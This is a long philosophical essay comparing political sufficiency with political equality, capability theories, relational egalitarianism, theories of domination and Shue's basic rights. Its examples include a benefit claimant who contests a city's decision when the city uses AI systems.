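In None, everyone has an equal say because nobody has any. There could still be laws, since the living might follow ones that the dead laid down, or a deity might create an algorithm that turns facts about society into perfectly just laws. All is surely better than None, even though people have an equal say in both. Political sufficiency explains why, because nobody in None has enough of a say.

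Egalitarians can reply that they want people to have votes and to have them equally. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that wanting people to have votes is an idea taken from political sufficiency. Another reply compares the cases to parenting. A parent who treats two children equally does something good, a parent who treats them unequally does something bad, and someone without children does neither. In the same way, All might be good and None merely neutral. Bengtson and Nielsen object that the people in None exist, unlike the childless person's children, and that None is bad for them.

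This seems right, but egalitarians can accept it with little change to their view by combining equality with a minimum, as Blau advised. The case where no one has a say shows that equality isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that inequalities above the minimum are harmless.

Political sufficiency has its own problem when the electorate grows. If we keep adding citizens with one vote each, each person's influence may eventually be so small that nobody has enough, even though everyone's say is still equal. Bengtson and Nielsen accept that there may be a limit on the size of a justifiable electorate, and don't find this strange. But they don't say what the limit is, so it's hard to know whether citizens of a very large democracy have enough of a say.

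Random+ is the same as Random Democracy. Bengtson and Nielsen think Random– is intuitively worse, and they conjecture that this is because Random clearly has too little of a say in Random–, while it is uncertain whether anyone does in Random+. The two cases seem alike in terms of political equality, because their inequalities are comparable.

An egalitarian could distinguish Random+ from Random– by counting how many people have more votes than the worst-off person. Only one person does in Random+, compared with nearly five million in Random–. Bengtson and Nielsen respond that this count makes Random+ as bad as Dictator, since only one person has more votes than the rest in each. But egalitarians can also consider the ratio between people's votes. In Random+, one person has twice as many votes as anyone else, whereas in Dictator one person has the only vote.

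It is also doubtful that Random's problem in Random– is too little influence. Random has one of 9,999,999 votes, almost exactly the share each person has in a country of ten million voters with one vote each. If those citizens have enough of a say, it is hard to see why Random doesn't, unless it is because the law has singled Random out to have half as many votes as anyone else.

### Is political sufficiency a separate view?

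Bengtson and Nielsen say that political sufficiency and political equality rest on different reasons, even if people have enough of a say only when they have an equal say. On their view, each person is entitled to effective influence over decisions that affect their life, just as each person is entitled to sufficient food. Equal votes follow because influence, unlike food, is positional, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have.

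Bengtson and Nielsen think this is the simpler theory. Egalitarians have to explain why votes should be shared equally when food need not be. If they say this is because votes are positional, they are really concerned with how much each person's vote is worth in absolute terms. Egalitarians might instead appeal to people's equal moral worth, but Bengtson and Nielsen reply that sufficientarians believe in it too.

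Bengtson and Nielsen also discuss a reviewer's objection to their view. A minority called the Greens has just won equal voting rights after decades without them. A Green tells Blue, a member of the majority, that society has finally recognized the Greens' entitlement to an equal say. Blue answers that Greens are entitled only to a sufficient say, and that only an equal say happens to be sufficient. The Green still seems to have a reasonable complaint.

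Bengtson and Nielsen reply that Blue makes the Greens' entitlement sound smaller than other people's, when nobody is entitled to more than a sufficient say. They add that the Greens' long exclusion may affect our reaction, and might entitle them to extra votes as compensation. The first reply removes an unfair feature of the example. But even if Blue politely explained that the same rule applied to everyone, the Green could say that Blue had misunderstood her claim. She wanted to be recognized as Blue's equal, and a certain amount of influence would not have satisfied her without that recognition.

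Whether political sufficiency requires equal votes also depends on what the say is for. John Stuart Mill thought it unjust to deny anyone a voice except to prevent greater evils, but he defended giving some people more votes because he thought their opinions were worth more. If having enough of a say means having enough opportunity to give or refuse consent, one vote might be enough even if others have two. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that this opportunity may have to be equal, and that Mill's reasons would not support equal votes for an egalitarian either. The second point is fair, but a sufficientarian who cares mainly about people being heard could still accept unequal votes.

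So Bengtson and Nielsen face a choice. If unequal influence always leaves someone with too little, the negative thesis, that inequalities above the threshold do not matter to justice, has nothing to apply to. Nielsen (2025) defends a general theory on which justice is fulfilled if, and only if, nobody is below the threshold in any relevant sphere. Applied to influence, this theory would then require the same distribution as political equality with a minimum. If unequal influence only sometimes leaves people with too little, as Blau thinks and the town with 10 aristocrats suggests, political sufficiency is clearly a separate view. But then it allows some people extra votes in some circumstances, and another principle is needed to justify "one person, one vote".

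Bengtson and Nielsen sometimes ask for less than strict equality. They write that a sufficient say requires an "at least roughly" equal distribution of influence, and that this may require roughly equal wealth, because money can buy influence. But B had a roughly equal share of the votes, 49%, and still had no say over the cake. If rough equality is sometimes enough, we need to know how unequal influence can be before someone no longer has a sufficient say.

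A legislature can give everyone exactly one vote without settling whether the reason is equality or sufficiency, but it cannot make money, free time or persuasiveness exactly equal. If it wants everyone to have enough influence, it must still decide how much more of these some citizens can have before others no longer have enough of a say.

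## What must people be able to do to stand as equal citizens?

A legislature that wants everyone to have enough influence could first decide what citizens should be able to do, then work out what votes, money and help they need to do it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Elizabeth Anderson all reason this way. They use the word "capability" for what a person is really able to do and be. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) illustrates the idea with an example from Sen. A starving person and a fasting person both go without food, but their capabilities differ because only the fasting person could choose to eat.

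Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, the abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that let the person use those abilities. Some societies teach people to discuss politics and then punish them for doing it. Others let anyone criticize the government but leave many people without the education to do so. In both cases people lack the combined capability. The idea of combined capabilities partly answers Young's objection that power is not a thing people hold, because a combined capability depends on institutions and other people as well as on the person who has it.

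### The same ability at a higher price

In 1951, Seebohm Rowntree's third survey of poverty in the English city of York found that working-class poverty had fallen from 31% to less than 3%. The survey used Rowntree's 1936 standard, which was based on nutritional and other basic requirements. The sociologist Peter Townsend then used a more generous standard and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960. He concluded that there are no absolute needs, because what people need depends on the society they live in.

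Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, agrees that the old standard was too low, but thinks Townsend drew the wrong conclusion from this. Sen argues that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities, such as the ability to get around by bicycle, but often relative in terms of commodities, such as the bicycle itself. His main example comes from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, whereas a day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The labourer needs the shirt to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than other people.

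Sen gives modern examples. A British child may need a television to keep up with lessons, while a Tanzanian child can get the same schooling without one. Where most families own cars, bus services may be so bad that a family without a car is worse off than it would be in a poorer country. Widespread ownership of freezers can change how shops sell food, which makes life harder for people without one.

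Sen gives two reasons for not making the threshold entirely relative. Someone who can buy only one Cadillac a day is not poor, even if the neighbours buy two. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hardship spread so widely that a purely relative measure might have shown no great increase in poverty. A purely relative measure of security would have the same defect. If all the courts in a country closed, everyone would be less safe, even if nobody fell behind anyone else.

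It is not always obvious whose possessions determine what a person needs. Peacock (2017), in *An Embarrassment of Riches and a Surplus of Shame*, examines the difficulties of using a community as the reference group and argues that Sen's view allows for "affluent poor" people. For power, the relevant group is often easier to identify because it is whoever the person has to deal with. A prosperous shopkeeper may have plenty of power in a dispute with a customer but very little in one with a bank.

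Sen also uses one of the economist Fred Hirsch's examples of a positional good, an uncrowded beach, which you can enjoy only if you know about it and most other people don't. Everyone can wear a linen shirt, and then nobody is ashamed, but a beach that everyone knows about is crowded. A government can therefore guarantee everyone the capability in Smith's example, to appear in public without shame, but not the capability to enjoy an uncrowded beach. Being heard is more like wearing the shirt, because everyone can be heard, but not everyone can get their way in a contested vote.

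### Anderson's democratic equality

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice* points out that the capability approach is not a theory of justice by itself. It doesn't tell us which capabilities people owe one another. Anderson proposed an answer in 1999 with a theory she called democratic equality. In her view, equality is a relation between people. They are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the others, and when nobody has to act inferior to be heard.

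Anderson thinks people have a claim to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to function as equal citizens. Society doesn't owe anyone card lessons, because being bad at cards doesn't make a person oppressed. It does owe people what they need in three roles:

- As human beings, they need food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and also the knowledge, self-confidence and freedom of thought to make their own decisions.
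- As participants in production, they need education, a free choice of occupation, access to the means of production, the right to make contracts, and fair value for their work.
- As citizens, they need the vote and free speech. They also need access to public places and services, and the ability to appear in public without shame.

The guarantee of effective access to these capabilities lasts for life, so people do not lose it by making a bad decision. They also cannot sign it away, since a contract to become a slave is void. The required level is whatever people need to stand as equals. In the United States, people need to be able to read English but not to have a doctorate in literature. For some capabilities, the level must be the same for everyone. Anderson's example is the number of votes each citizen has.

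Once everyone has these freedoms, Anderson finds further income inequality much less troubling in itself. She rejects Rawls's difference principle, which permits income inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, because it could demand large sacrifices from people slightly higher up for tiny gains at the bottom. But she thinks the acceptable income gap depends partly on how easily people can turn money into status or influence over elections, so stronger barriers to this allow a larger gap.

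Suppose no citizen may have more than twice as much influence as another. If influence rises in proportion to income, nobody may have more than twice anyone else's income. If influence rises only with the square root of income, the limit is four times. If the barriers between money and influence are so strong that influence rises with the tenth root of income, one citizen could have 1,024 times another's income and still have only twice the influence. So Anderson can accept a very large gap in income, but only if the gap in influence is limited, and she doesn't say what that limit should be.

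Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, objects that Anderson and similar theorists still deny that inequality matters in itself. Some of Deveaux's evidence comes from a study of more than 18,000 British civil servants that began in 1967. Men in the lower ranks had heart disease at three times the rate of men at the top, although none of them were poor. Smoking, obesity and similar factors explained only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease, and the researchers attributed the lower ranks' poorer health to stress and a lack of control over their work.

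Barriers between money and status would not have helped these men, because their low status came from their jobs. The study is therefore evidence against the hope that such barriers will make inequality harmless. It is weaker evidence against income gaps themselves, because if lack of control was the cause, giving junior staff more say over their work might have protected them without changing anyone's pay.

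Another criticism is that people are partly responsible for how much they compare themselves with others. Anderson describes a single mother who couldn't pay her utility bills because she had bought her daughter an expensive T-shirt. *Anderson on Economic Inequality, Domination, and Stigmatization* (Cato Unbound, 2009) replies that the mother had the wrong priorities. This criticism has some force against a minimum based on shame, but much less where power is concerned, because a tenant whose landlord hires a lawyer can't avoid the consequences by caring less about what the landlord has.

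In at least one case, Anderson's theory leads to a definite amount. A parent who stays at home to care for children may depend entirely on a partner's wages. Anderson thinks the parent should get enough of this income not to be vulnerable to domination, that is, to another person's power to interfere at will. She therefore supports a proposal by the political theorist Susan Moller Okin to split paychecks between husband and wife. Enough means half in this case, because the parent is vulnerable when the partner controls the money.

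### Capabilities that have to be equal

Nussbaum thinks a decent government must bring every citizen above an "ample" threshold in ten central capabilities. One covers security, including being safe from violent assault, and another covers voice, including being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. As in Axelsen and Nielsen's theory of freedom from duress, a surplus in one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another. Nussbaum takes no position on inequalities above the threshold, so she is not committed to the negative thesis.

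But for some capabilities, Nussbaum thinks that nobody has enough unless everyone has the same. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult their dignity, even if half were ample. So would giving religious minorities some freedom of worship, but less than the majority. She thinks all political entitlements must be equal in this way. Like Axelsen and Nielsen, she treats housing differently, since a decent standard may be enough. Education may require equality or something close to it. Deveaux reports a similar view from the philosopher Debra Satz, who thinks that children in segregated schools don't get an adequate education for citizenship, even if their teaching and resources seem adequate.

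Nussbaum's test is whether a smaller share is an insult. If the police reached one district in five minutes and another in fifty, people in the second could reasonably feel that the city valued them less. They would have no such complaint if a rich neighbour bought better locks. So the test supports equal public protection but only adequate private protection. It doesn't settle what to do when private protection endangers others, as with the armed guards on the distrustful street.

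The test also works better for votes than for influence. A law that gives some people fewer votes is insulting, but people with equal votes can still have very unequal influence if some of them own newspapers. Rawls deals with this by distinguishing a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. Two believers have the same religious liberty even if only one can afford a pilgrimage, and Rawls doesn't think justice requires the state to pay for the other's trip. He accepts that most liberties will be worth more to some people than to others.

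The political liberties are an exception. Rawls says their worth must be "approximately equal, or at least sufficiently equal", so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence decisions. He calls this their fair value. People with the same ability and motivation should have about the same chance of influence, whether they are rich or poor. People's actual influence can still differ, since some are more interested in politics or better at it. Rawls singles out these liberties because political debate has limited space, so people with greater means can crowd out the rest.

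Rawls also doubts that an income floor could secure fair value. Welfare-state capitalism provides a social minimum but lets a few people own most of the productive property, and one of his main reasons for rejecting it is that it doesn't guarantee fair value. Anderson puts more trust in barriers between money and politics. Which of them is right depends on how well such barriers work, but both would limit the gap in political opportunity. Rawls's phrase "sufficiently equal", like Bengtson and Nielsen's rough equality, doesn't specify how large that gap may be.

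### Contesting an official decision

We can apply these theories to an ordinary case. Rosa receives a disability benefit. Her city stops the payments because its records say she has a job, but the job belongs to another woman with the same name. Rosa should be able to contest the decision. That means she can find out why the city made it, put together a reply, and have someone with the authority to change the decision consider her reply before she runs out of money. This capability stays the same in all three of the following situations:

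| Who works for the city | What Rosa has to answer | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | A one-page letter | The ability to read, a free afternoon and the bus fare to the office |
| Lawyers | Thirty pages of legal argument | A lawyer or a good advice centre, and several weeks |
| AI systems | A finding based on millions of records, with an instant rebuttal to each of her points | Access to the records, an AI system that can check the finding, and an official who can overrule it |

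Rosa needs more powerful means in each successive row, but they need not be more expensive. An AI system may cost her much less than a lawyer. If it is good enough, she could find it easier to contest the decision in the third situation than in the second. Smith's linen shirt, by contrast, was an extra expense for the labourer.

Rosa may also need more because other claimants have more. If most of them use AI systems to write their appeals, the city may close the counter where people get help, just as bus services decline when most families own cars. Rosa may then be unable to appeal without an AI system, even if the city's letters are as simple as before. The city could solve this by giving her a system or by keeping the counter open.

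Keeping up with the city itself is harder. The labourer's neighbours don't wear linen to shame him, and they don't buy something finer once he has a shirt. But if Rosa finds a good lawyer, the city can hire a better one. Whether any level of help would be enough for her depends on the kind of dispute. The mistake about her job is a matter of fact, and once she has proved it, a fair judge should correct it no matter how good the city's lawyers are. If the dispute were about how much pain she is in, skilful argument would matter more, so her chances would depend more on the gap between the two sides. And if Rosa and another applicant were competing for the city's last accessible apartment, no amount of help could get it for both of them.

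The city can also reduce what Rosa needs by changing the rules. It could give its reasons in plain language, show her the records, accept the burden of proof, and keep paying her until the hearing. With these rules, a free afternoon and the bus fare might be enough again, even against a city with excellent AI systems. The rules leave the city's advantage in legal skill in place but limit what the city can achieve with it, as Anderson's barriers do for money.

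Giving everyone the same help would leave them with different capabilities. Sen stresses that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, and that old or disabled people often need more. An AI system that is enough for Rosa may be useless to a claimant who can't describe his situation clearly in writing.

Rosa also needs to be able to rely on the help. Nussbaum calls this capability security, an idea she takes from the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. Her example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who left an abusive husband and lived on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her many opportunities, but they could have called it in at any time. A later loan from a women's organization was more secure, because she could keep it as long as she worked and made the payments. If Rosa depends on a free AI system that its owner can withdraw, she is in much the same position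 as Vasanti was with the first loan. Nussbaum adds that even a constitutional right gives little security to people who can't get to court.

### A test or an amount?

Poverty researchers have turned capabilities into amounts of money. A World Bank blog post describes how the economists Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon use one poverty line for physical survival and another for social inclusion. A person has to be above both to avoid poverty. Suppose survival costs $2 a day and inclusion costs a third of the average income. If the average is $3 a day, inclusion costs $1, so the poverty line is $2. If the average is $30, inclusion costs $10, so the line rises to $10.

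One objection in the post is that the cost of inclusion can't shrink towards zero in very poor countries, because even there a linen shirt costs something. The inclusion line could instead be, say, $1 plus a third of the average income. It would then be $2 in the poorer country, where the average is $3, and $11 in the richer one, where the average is $30. The line would be five and a half times as high in the richer country, while the average income is ten times as high.

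A similar formula for Rosa's case would combine a fixed part, such as literacy and a hearing, with a part that rose with the city's resources. It would be much harder to work out, though. Researchers can find out what people wear and how much it costs, but how much help Rosa needs depends on the particular office, the rules of the hearing and the kind of dispute. We may learn very little about any of these from the average claimant's resources.

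Nussbaum leaves the exact threshold to each country's constitution, courts and legislature, and advises them to be ambitious without being utopian. She also claims that every country currently falls short. *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, a 2013 critique, argues that thresholds set this way can't show which countries should help which, and might even justify transfers from poor countries to rich ones. This could happen if a rich country set itself a very high standard and missed it by more than a poor country missed a modest one.

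Local thresholds are even riskier for power, because a government that sets the minimum say people must have is setting a limit on its own power. Sen criticizes the many British studies that counted people as poor if their income was below the official benefit level. By that measure, the government could have reduced poverty by cutting benefits. Similarly, a government could meet a minimum for political say by setting it very low.

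Capability theories give definite amounts in only a few cases, such as one vote each or half of a couple's wages, and in these cases enough means equal. Elsewhere they provide a test that a city could use. For example, it could enter mistakes into the files of a hundred volunteers and count how many got them corrected within a month. If ninety succeeded when the office relied on clerks, but only sixty after it bought an AI system, people would have lost some of their capability to contest decisions, even if their legal rights and resources were unchanged. The city could then give claimants better help or stop using the system in appeals. Either would be enough for this capability if it brought the number back up to ninety.

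## Why do relational egalitarians object to the gap itself?

A city that helped every claimant get the city's mistakes corrected would meet this kind of minimum even if its officials remained far more powerful than the people they dealt with. Relational egalitarians, who think justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, doubt that this is enough, because a minimum doesn't limit what people with far more power can do to those who have only the minimum.

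This worry can lead to two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a large gap causes harm, such as fear, illness or exploitation. The other is that the gap is wrong in itself, even if no harm follows. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) similarly distinguishes instrumental from non-instrumental objections to hierarchy. If a court made a neighbour's fifty guards harmless, only the second objection would remain. The study of British civil servants, which linked low rank to heart disease, supports only the claim about harm.

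### Control over other people's lives

One of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's objections to inequality is that it can give some people an unacceptable degree of control over the lives of others. Very rich people can often determine which jobs are available in a town and what it is like to live there. If one family owns the factory, the newspaper and most of the houses, it can decide whether the town has a future, even if everyone there earns a decent wage.

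This objection is to what a gap in wealth brings about, so Scanlon could presumably tolerate the family's fortune if workers and tenants had enough say over the factory and the houses. Frankfurt and Anderson hoped to separate money from power in much the same way. But a gap in power over other people can't be separated from control, because the family's power over the townspeople is its control over them. Anyone who objects to unacceptable control therefore already objects to some gaps in power, though not to mere differences in what people can do for themselves.

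### Kolodny on inferiority

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) goes further in *The Pecking Order*, where he argues that everyone has a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. One person can be another's inferior in three ways. The first is to be under the other's power or authority, as an employee is under a boss's. The second is to have less power over third parties, as a member of a low caste has less than a member of a high caste, even if the two never meet. The third is to be shown less respect than the other for no good reason. Only human beings can be superiors in this sense, so an employee isn't inferior to a company, but may be inferior to the people who run it.

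Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, separates inferiority from insecurity by imagining a society that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people. The two punishments deter equally well, so the difference makes nobody less safe, but it is still objectionable. The example is persuasive about respect, but it doesn't show that unequal power can be wrong without doing harm, because neither group in it has more power than the other.

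Kolodny thinks that "tempering factors" can make an inequality of power less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, lists the main ones. An inequality may last only as long as a chance encounter. It may exist only in one setting, like a flight attendant's authority over passengers, or cover only certain matters, like a teacher's authority over students. The weaker person may also be able to leave. These factors restrict when, where and over what the flight attendant has power, but they don't make her less powerful at the moment she tells a passenger to sit down.

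The state's power is lasting and hard to escape, so Kolodny adds factors for officials. Impersonal reasons should justify their power, and they should have no more discretion than those reasons support. They should live under the laws they make and answer to citizens for what they do. Citizens should also have equal opportunities to influence officials. Sharp notes that this leads Kolodny to favour substantial limits on inequality of wealth. But Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary if the other factors are present.

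Sharp complains that Kolodny never identifies the human interest that inferiority damages. Sharp also wonders why being under someone's power and getting less respect should be grounds for the same kind of complaint. Kolodny could fairly answer that justification has to stop somewhere, but that gives him little to say to someone who sees nothing wrong with a harmless hierarchy.

### Relating as equals

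The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from personal relationships, where he thinks two people relate as equals when each is disposed to let the other's important interests count as much as their own in the decisions they make together. If a husband's interests always prevail over his wife's, they don't relate as equals, however comfortable her life is. Scheffler also describes a rich friend who insists on restaurants that the other can't afford, then pays for both. The poorer friend eats well but doesn't have an equal say in where they go.

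Scheffler thinks a version of the requirement applies to a whole society, whose members should accept that equally important interests count equally in collective decisions, no matter whose they are. This rule governs how people decide, not how much power they have, so a powerful person with the right attitude might satisfy it. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff thinks it is easy to explain why friends need equal power, but hard to show that the norms of friendship apply to citizens who have never met.

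Christian Schemmel accepts more inequality of power. Bengtson and Nielsen write in *Relational Justice* that Schemmel thinks some inequality of power serves valuable purposes in social cooperation, and that such inequality is objectionable only when it involves domination. He also cares about the attitudes institutions express in how they treat people. Whether he would object to a particular gap in power therefore depends largely on what counts as domination.

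### Lovett and Pettit on domination

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Frank Lovett argues that a society's institutions should minimize avoidable domination. In his analysis, one person dominates another when three conditions hold. The dominated person depends on the relationship, meaning that leaving it would bring unreasonable hardship. The other person has more power, and that power is arbitrary because the dominated person has no effective check on it. Removing any one of these conditions ends the domination, so narrowing the gap in power is only one of three remedies.

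In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae argues that it does. Some theorists think arbitrary power is enough, even between equals. Suppose two neighbours have fifty guards each and no law restrains either. If MacRae is right, neither dominates the other, though both may be afraid. If arbitrary power were enough, each would dominate the other, and giving them equal forces would not have ended the domination.

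Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, focuses on the power to interfere. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines someone who finds every door open only because a doorkeeper who could shut them chooses not to. That person isn't free, because the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge.

Pettit wants the law to give all citizens equal and adequate security in their basic liberties, such as speaking freely and choosing where to live, but he does not conclude that everyone must have equal power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how much security is adequate. People have enough security when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. In a passage quoted by Bookforum,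 he says that people should be able to do this by "the most demanding local standards".

So the eyeball test sets a kind of floor. It allows any gap in power that gives nobody good reason for fear or deference. People can pass without complete protection, because some interference is trivial and the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

Unlike contentment, the test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a dictator's happy subjects fail it and a timid person with nothing to fear passes. But as with Axelsen and Nielsen's freedom from duress, people can need more protection to pass when others have more power. The reference to local standards is also a weakness, because even the most demanding local standard may be low where everyone is used to bowing to landlords.

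### A benevolent neighbour

Matthew Kramer's "gentle giant" could interfere with a whole community at will, but he has no wish to and goes to live on a nearby hill. Icardi reports that the giant's power generally counts as domination in the republican sense, while Kolodny does not regard this as a relation of inferiority. To compare the theories more closely, we can give the giant's role to Victor, who lives on the street of households with armed guards. Victor has five hundred guards and Helen has five. He is kind and has never threatened anyone. But Helen gets all her water from his well, she can't afford to move, and no court could stop him if he changed.

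All three of Lovett's conditions hold. Pettit would also object, since Helen lives as she likes only because Victor lets her. Scanlon could object to Victor's control over her water. But Victor might satisfy Scheffler's requirement if he gives Helen's interests the same weight as his own.

According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks unequal power makes Helen inferior to Victor if he uses it or welcomes it, or if she responds with fear or gratitude. If Victor regrets his power and Helen never thinks about it, she may not be his inferior. Pettit finds this too subjective, because it suggests that Helen could end her inferiority by becoming defiant, and could blame herself if she didn't. Pettit's reading may be too simple, since Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, cites Kolodny for the view that people could discover an inferiority they hadn't noticed and complain about it afterwards.

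For the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, whether Victor dominates Helen depends on where his power comes from. A mugger in a park may have power over you only until somebody stops him. In a sexist society, a man's power over a woman lasts because social norms support it. Gädeke counts only the second kind as domination, so Victor would dominate Helen if the street's customs put him above her, but not merely because he had more guards. This seems too lenient if nobody on the street can stop five hundred guards.

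We can now change the example in three ways:

| Change | Objections that fall away | Objections that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Helen needs nothing from Victor, and a river keeps his guards away from her | Lovett's, Pettit's, Schemmel's and Scanlon's, because Victor has no power over her | Kolodny's, if Victor has power over other people that Helen lacks |
| Helen can move to an equally good street at little cost | Lovett's, because she no longer depends on Victor, and most of Kolodny's | Pettit's, if Victor could act before she left |
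| Independent courts and police can enforce rules against Victor | Lovett's, Pettit's and Schemmel's, because his power is no longer arbitrary | Scanlon's, Kolodny's and Scheffler's, if he still runs the street by lawful means |

In the first case, the river prevents Victor from doing anything to Helen. If she only dug her own well, she would need nothing from him, but she would still depend on him in Lovett's sense, because she could escape his guards only by giving up her home. Anyone who still objects with the river in place is objecting to the gap itself. Kolodny might object, because having less power over others than Victor has can make Helen his inferior. But Kolodny's model for this kind of inferiority is caste, and low-caste people usually suffer contempt and exclusion as well. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who remarks that many things are wrong with slavery and caste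 at once, so it is hard to tell which of them explains our intuitions.

In the second case, the cost of moving limits what Victor can demand. If it costs Helen $10,000 to leave, he can impose nearly $10,000 worth of burdens before she would be better off elsewhere, whereas he can impose very little if it costs her $100. But being able to leave protects her only from treatment she can see coming, since she would not have time to escape a surprise raid at night.

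Being able to leave is also less useful if every street has someone like Victor. Nineteenth-century "labour republicans", discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), complained that workers could choose their boss but could not do without one. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even if a basic income lets those workers live without a job. If so, an individual's freedom to leave may not be enough to end domination.

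Enforceable rules protect Helen the most. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being there. If the police can stop five hundred guards, Helen is safe whether or not Victor stays kind. Victor still has a hundred times as many guards as she does, but for Pettit and Lovett this no longer matters. Yet he could lawfully buy the shops and most of the houses, and the neighbours might start asking his opinion before they did anything. Scanlon could object to the purchases and Kolodny to the deference. Scheffler could object if Victor's interests counted for more than Helen's whenever the neighbours made a decision together.

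A police force that can defeat Victor is itself a much stronger neighbour. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share control of the state equally enough that people who lose a decision can put it down to bad luck. If the government builds a prison near Helen's house, for example, she should have good reason to think the decision didn't depend on anyone's ill will towards her.

Making everyone equally strong wouldn't remove the need for rules. If every household had five guards, any two households could join forces and outnumber Helen's guards ten to five. Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem, and it threatens to make domination inescapable. Lovett replies that a group dominates someone only if its members are already poised to act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the restroom, where each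 diner can count on the others to help throw him out. A professor's students could also force the professor out of the room if they all tried, but usually none can expect the others to join in. Helen's safety among equals would depend on both how many guards her neighbours had and what they expected of one another.

### Enough standing instead of equal standing

Relational egalitarians often argue from slavery, racism and domination. In 2023, Bengtson and Nielsen pointed out that these examples don't show that people must relate as equals, because it might be enough for them to relate as "sufficients", meaning people whose standing is high enough. On their account, sufficients must treat each other as persons with dignity and accept that others' lives matter as much as their own, but they don't need equal social standing.

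Bengtson and Nielsen compare two societies. In one, everybody regards everyone, including themselves, as beasts without dignity. In the other, people respect one another's equal moral worth, but the cultural elite looks down on the uncultivated, and the highly educated exclude others from their circles. The first society is more equal, but the second seems better. As with the country where nobody has a vote, Bengtson and Nielsen think egalitarians need a minimum to explain why.

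They distinguish three versions of relational sufficientarianism:

- The pattern-monist version applies the negative thesis to standing, so inequalities are not unjust once everyone relates as sufficients. This is the only version that is incompatible with relational egalitarianism.
- The shift version applies Shields's shift thesis instead, so equal standing can still matter beyond that point.
- In the spheric version, how much standing is enough depends on the context. In democratic decisions, for instance, it might be nothing less than equal standing.

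The pattern-monist version seems open to the usual complaint that sufficientarians ignore huge inequalities above the threshold. Bengtson and Nielsen think the complaint is weaker here, because it makes little sense to say that one person has 10 units of standing and another has 1,000. That may be true of respect, but power often varies in amount. For example, Victor's five hundred guards could do things to Helen that fifty could not.

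Bengtson and Nielsen favour a pluralist view that draws on the other two versions: spouses must relate as equals, but fellow citizens need only relate as sufficients. An employer may have authority over an employee at work, but may not make her take a daily drug test just to show off that authority. This view helps with a problem Scheffler himself raised, which is that doctors have authority over patients, and teachers over students, yet these relationships hardly seem unjust.

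Egalitarians can reply that Kolodny's tempering factors already explain this without a threshold, since a teacher's authority is limited to certain matters and ends when the course does. They could also appeal to people's equal moral worth, but sufficientarians accept that too, as in the debate about votes. Bengtson and Nielsen admit that they haven't refuted relational egalitarianism and that someone still has to say where the thresholds lie.

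In *Distributive sufficiency, inequality-blindness and disrespectful treatment*, Harting also recommends a hybrid view to sufficientarians who want to take account of unequal relationships. Bengtson and Nielsen suspect that their disagreement with moderate egalitarians such as Schemmel may be merely verbal, but their disagreement with Kolodny is substantive. Even when enforceable rules bind Victor, his neighbours may defer to him for no good reason. Kolodny, unlike a pattern-monist sufficientarian, can call this an injustice to Helen even if everyone accepts that her life matters as much as Victor's.

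## How much security is enough when the threats change?

Courts and police protected Helen from Victor without taking away any of his guards. The American philosopher Henry Shue makes this kind of protection part of the meaning of a right. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he defines a moral right as the rational basis for a justified demand that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of something against standard threats.

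"Demand" means people can insist on what they have a right to, instead of asking for it as a favour. "Actual enjoyment" rules out a promise that exists only on paper. The guarantee also has to come from social arrangements, not luck. A woman who gets home unharmed because the local gang happens to be elsewhere isn't enjoying a right to safety.

Standard threats are common, serious and remediable dangers. Shue doesn't think people are entitled to protection from every conceivable danger, or from dangers that nobody can remove, such as eventual death. A government violates people's rights if it ignores armed robbery, but not if it has no defence against meteorites.

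### Rights that other rights depend on

Shue calls a right basic if people have to enjoy it in order to enjoy any other right. His main examples are security and subsistence. In *Security and Subsistence*, the first chapter of the book, he defines security as physical security, meaning freedom from murder, torture, rape, assault and the like, and subsistence as minimal economic security, including clean air, clean water and adequate food.

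The argument starts from the premise that everyone has a right to something. Whatever that is, some other things are necessary for enjoying it as a right, so everyone has a right to those things too. For example, people don't enjoy a right to hold meetings if thugs can credibly threaten to beat anyone who attends. Starving people don't enjoy it either, since they may be too weak to go, and whoever controls their food can make them stay at home.

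Some critics deny that every right depends on other rights in this way. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, discusses Thomas Pogge's counterexample of an author who is afraid to go out at night but seems able to collect royalties. Shue can answer that anyone able to attack the author could also force him to hand over the royalties, so he has no guarantee of keeping them. This is a good answer about violence, but the case for subsistence is more disputed. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, concludes that the argument doesn't establish a moral human right to subsistence, though a modified version might support a legal one.

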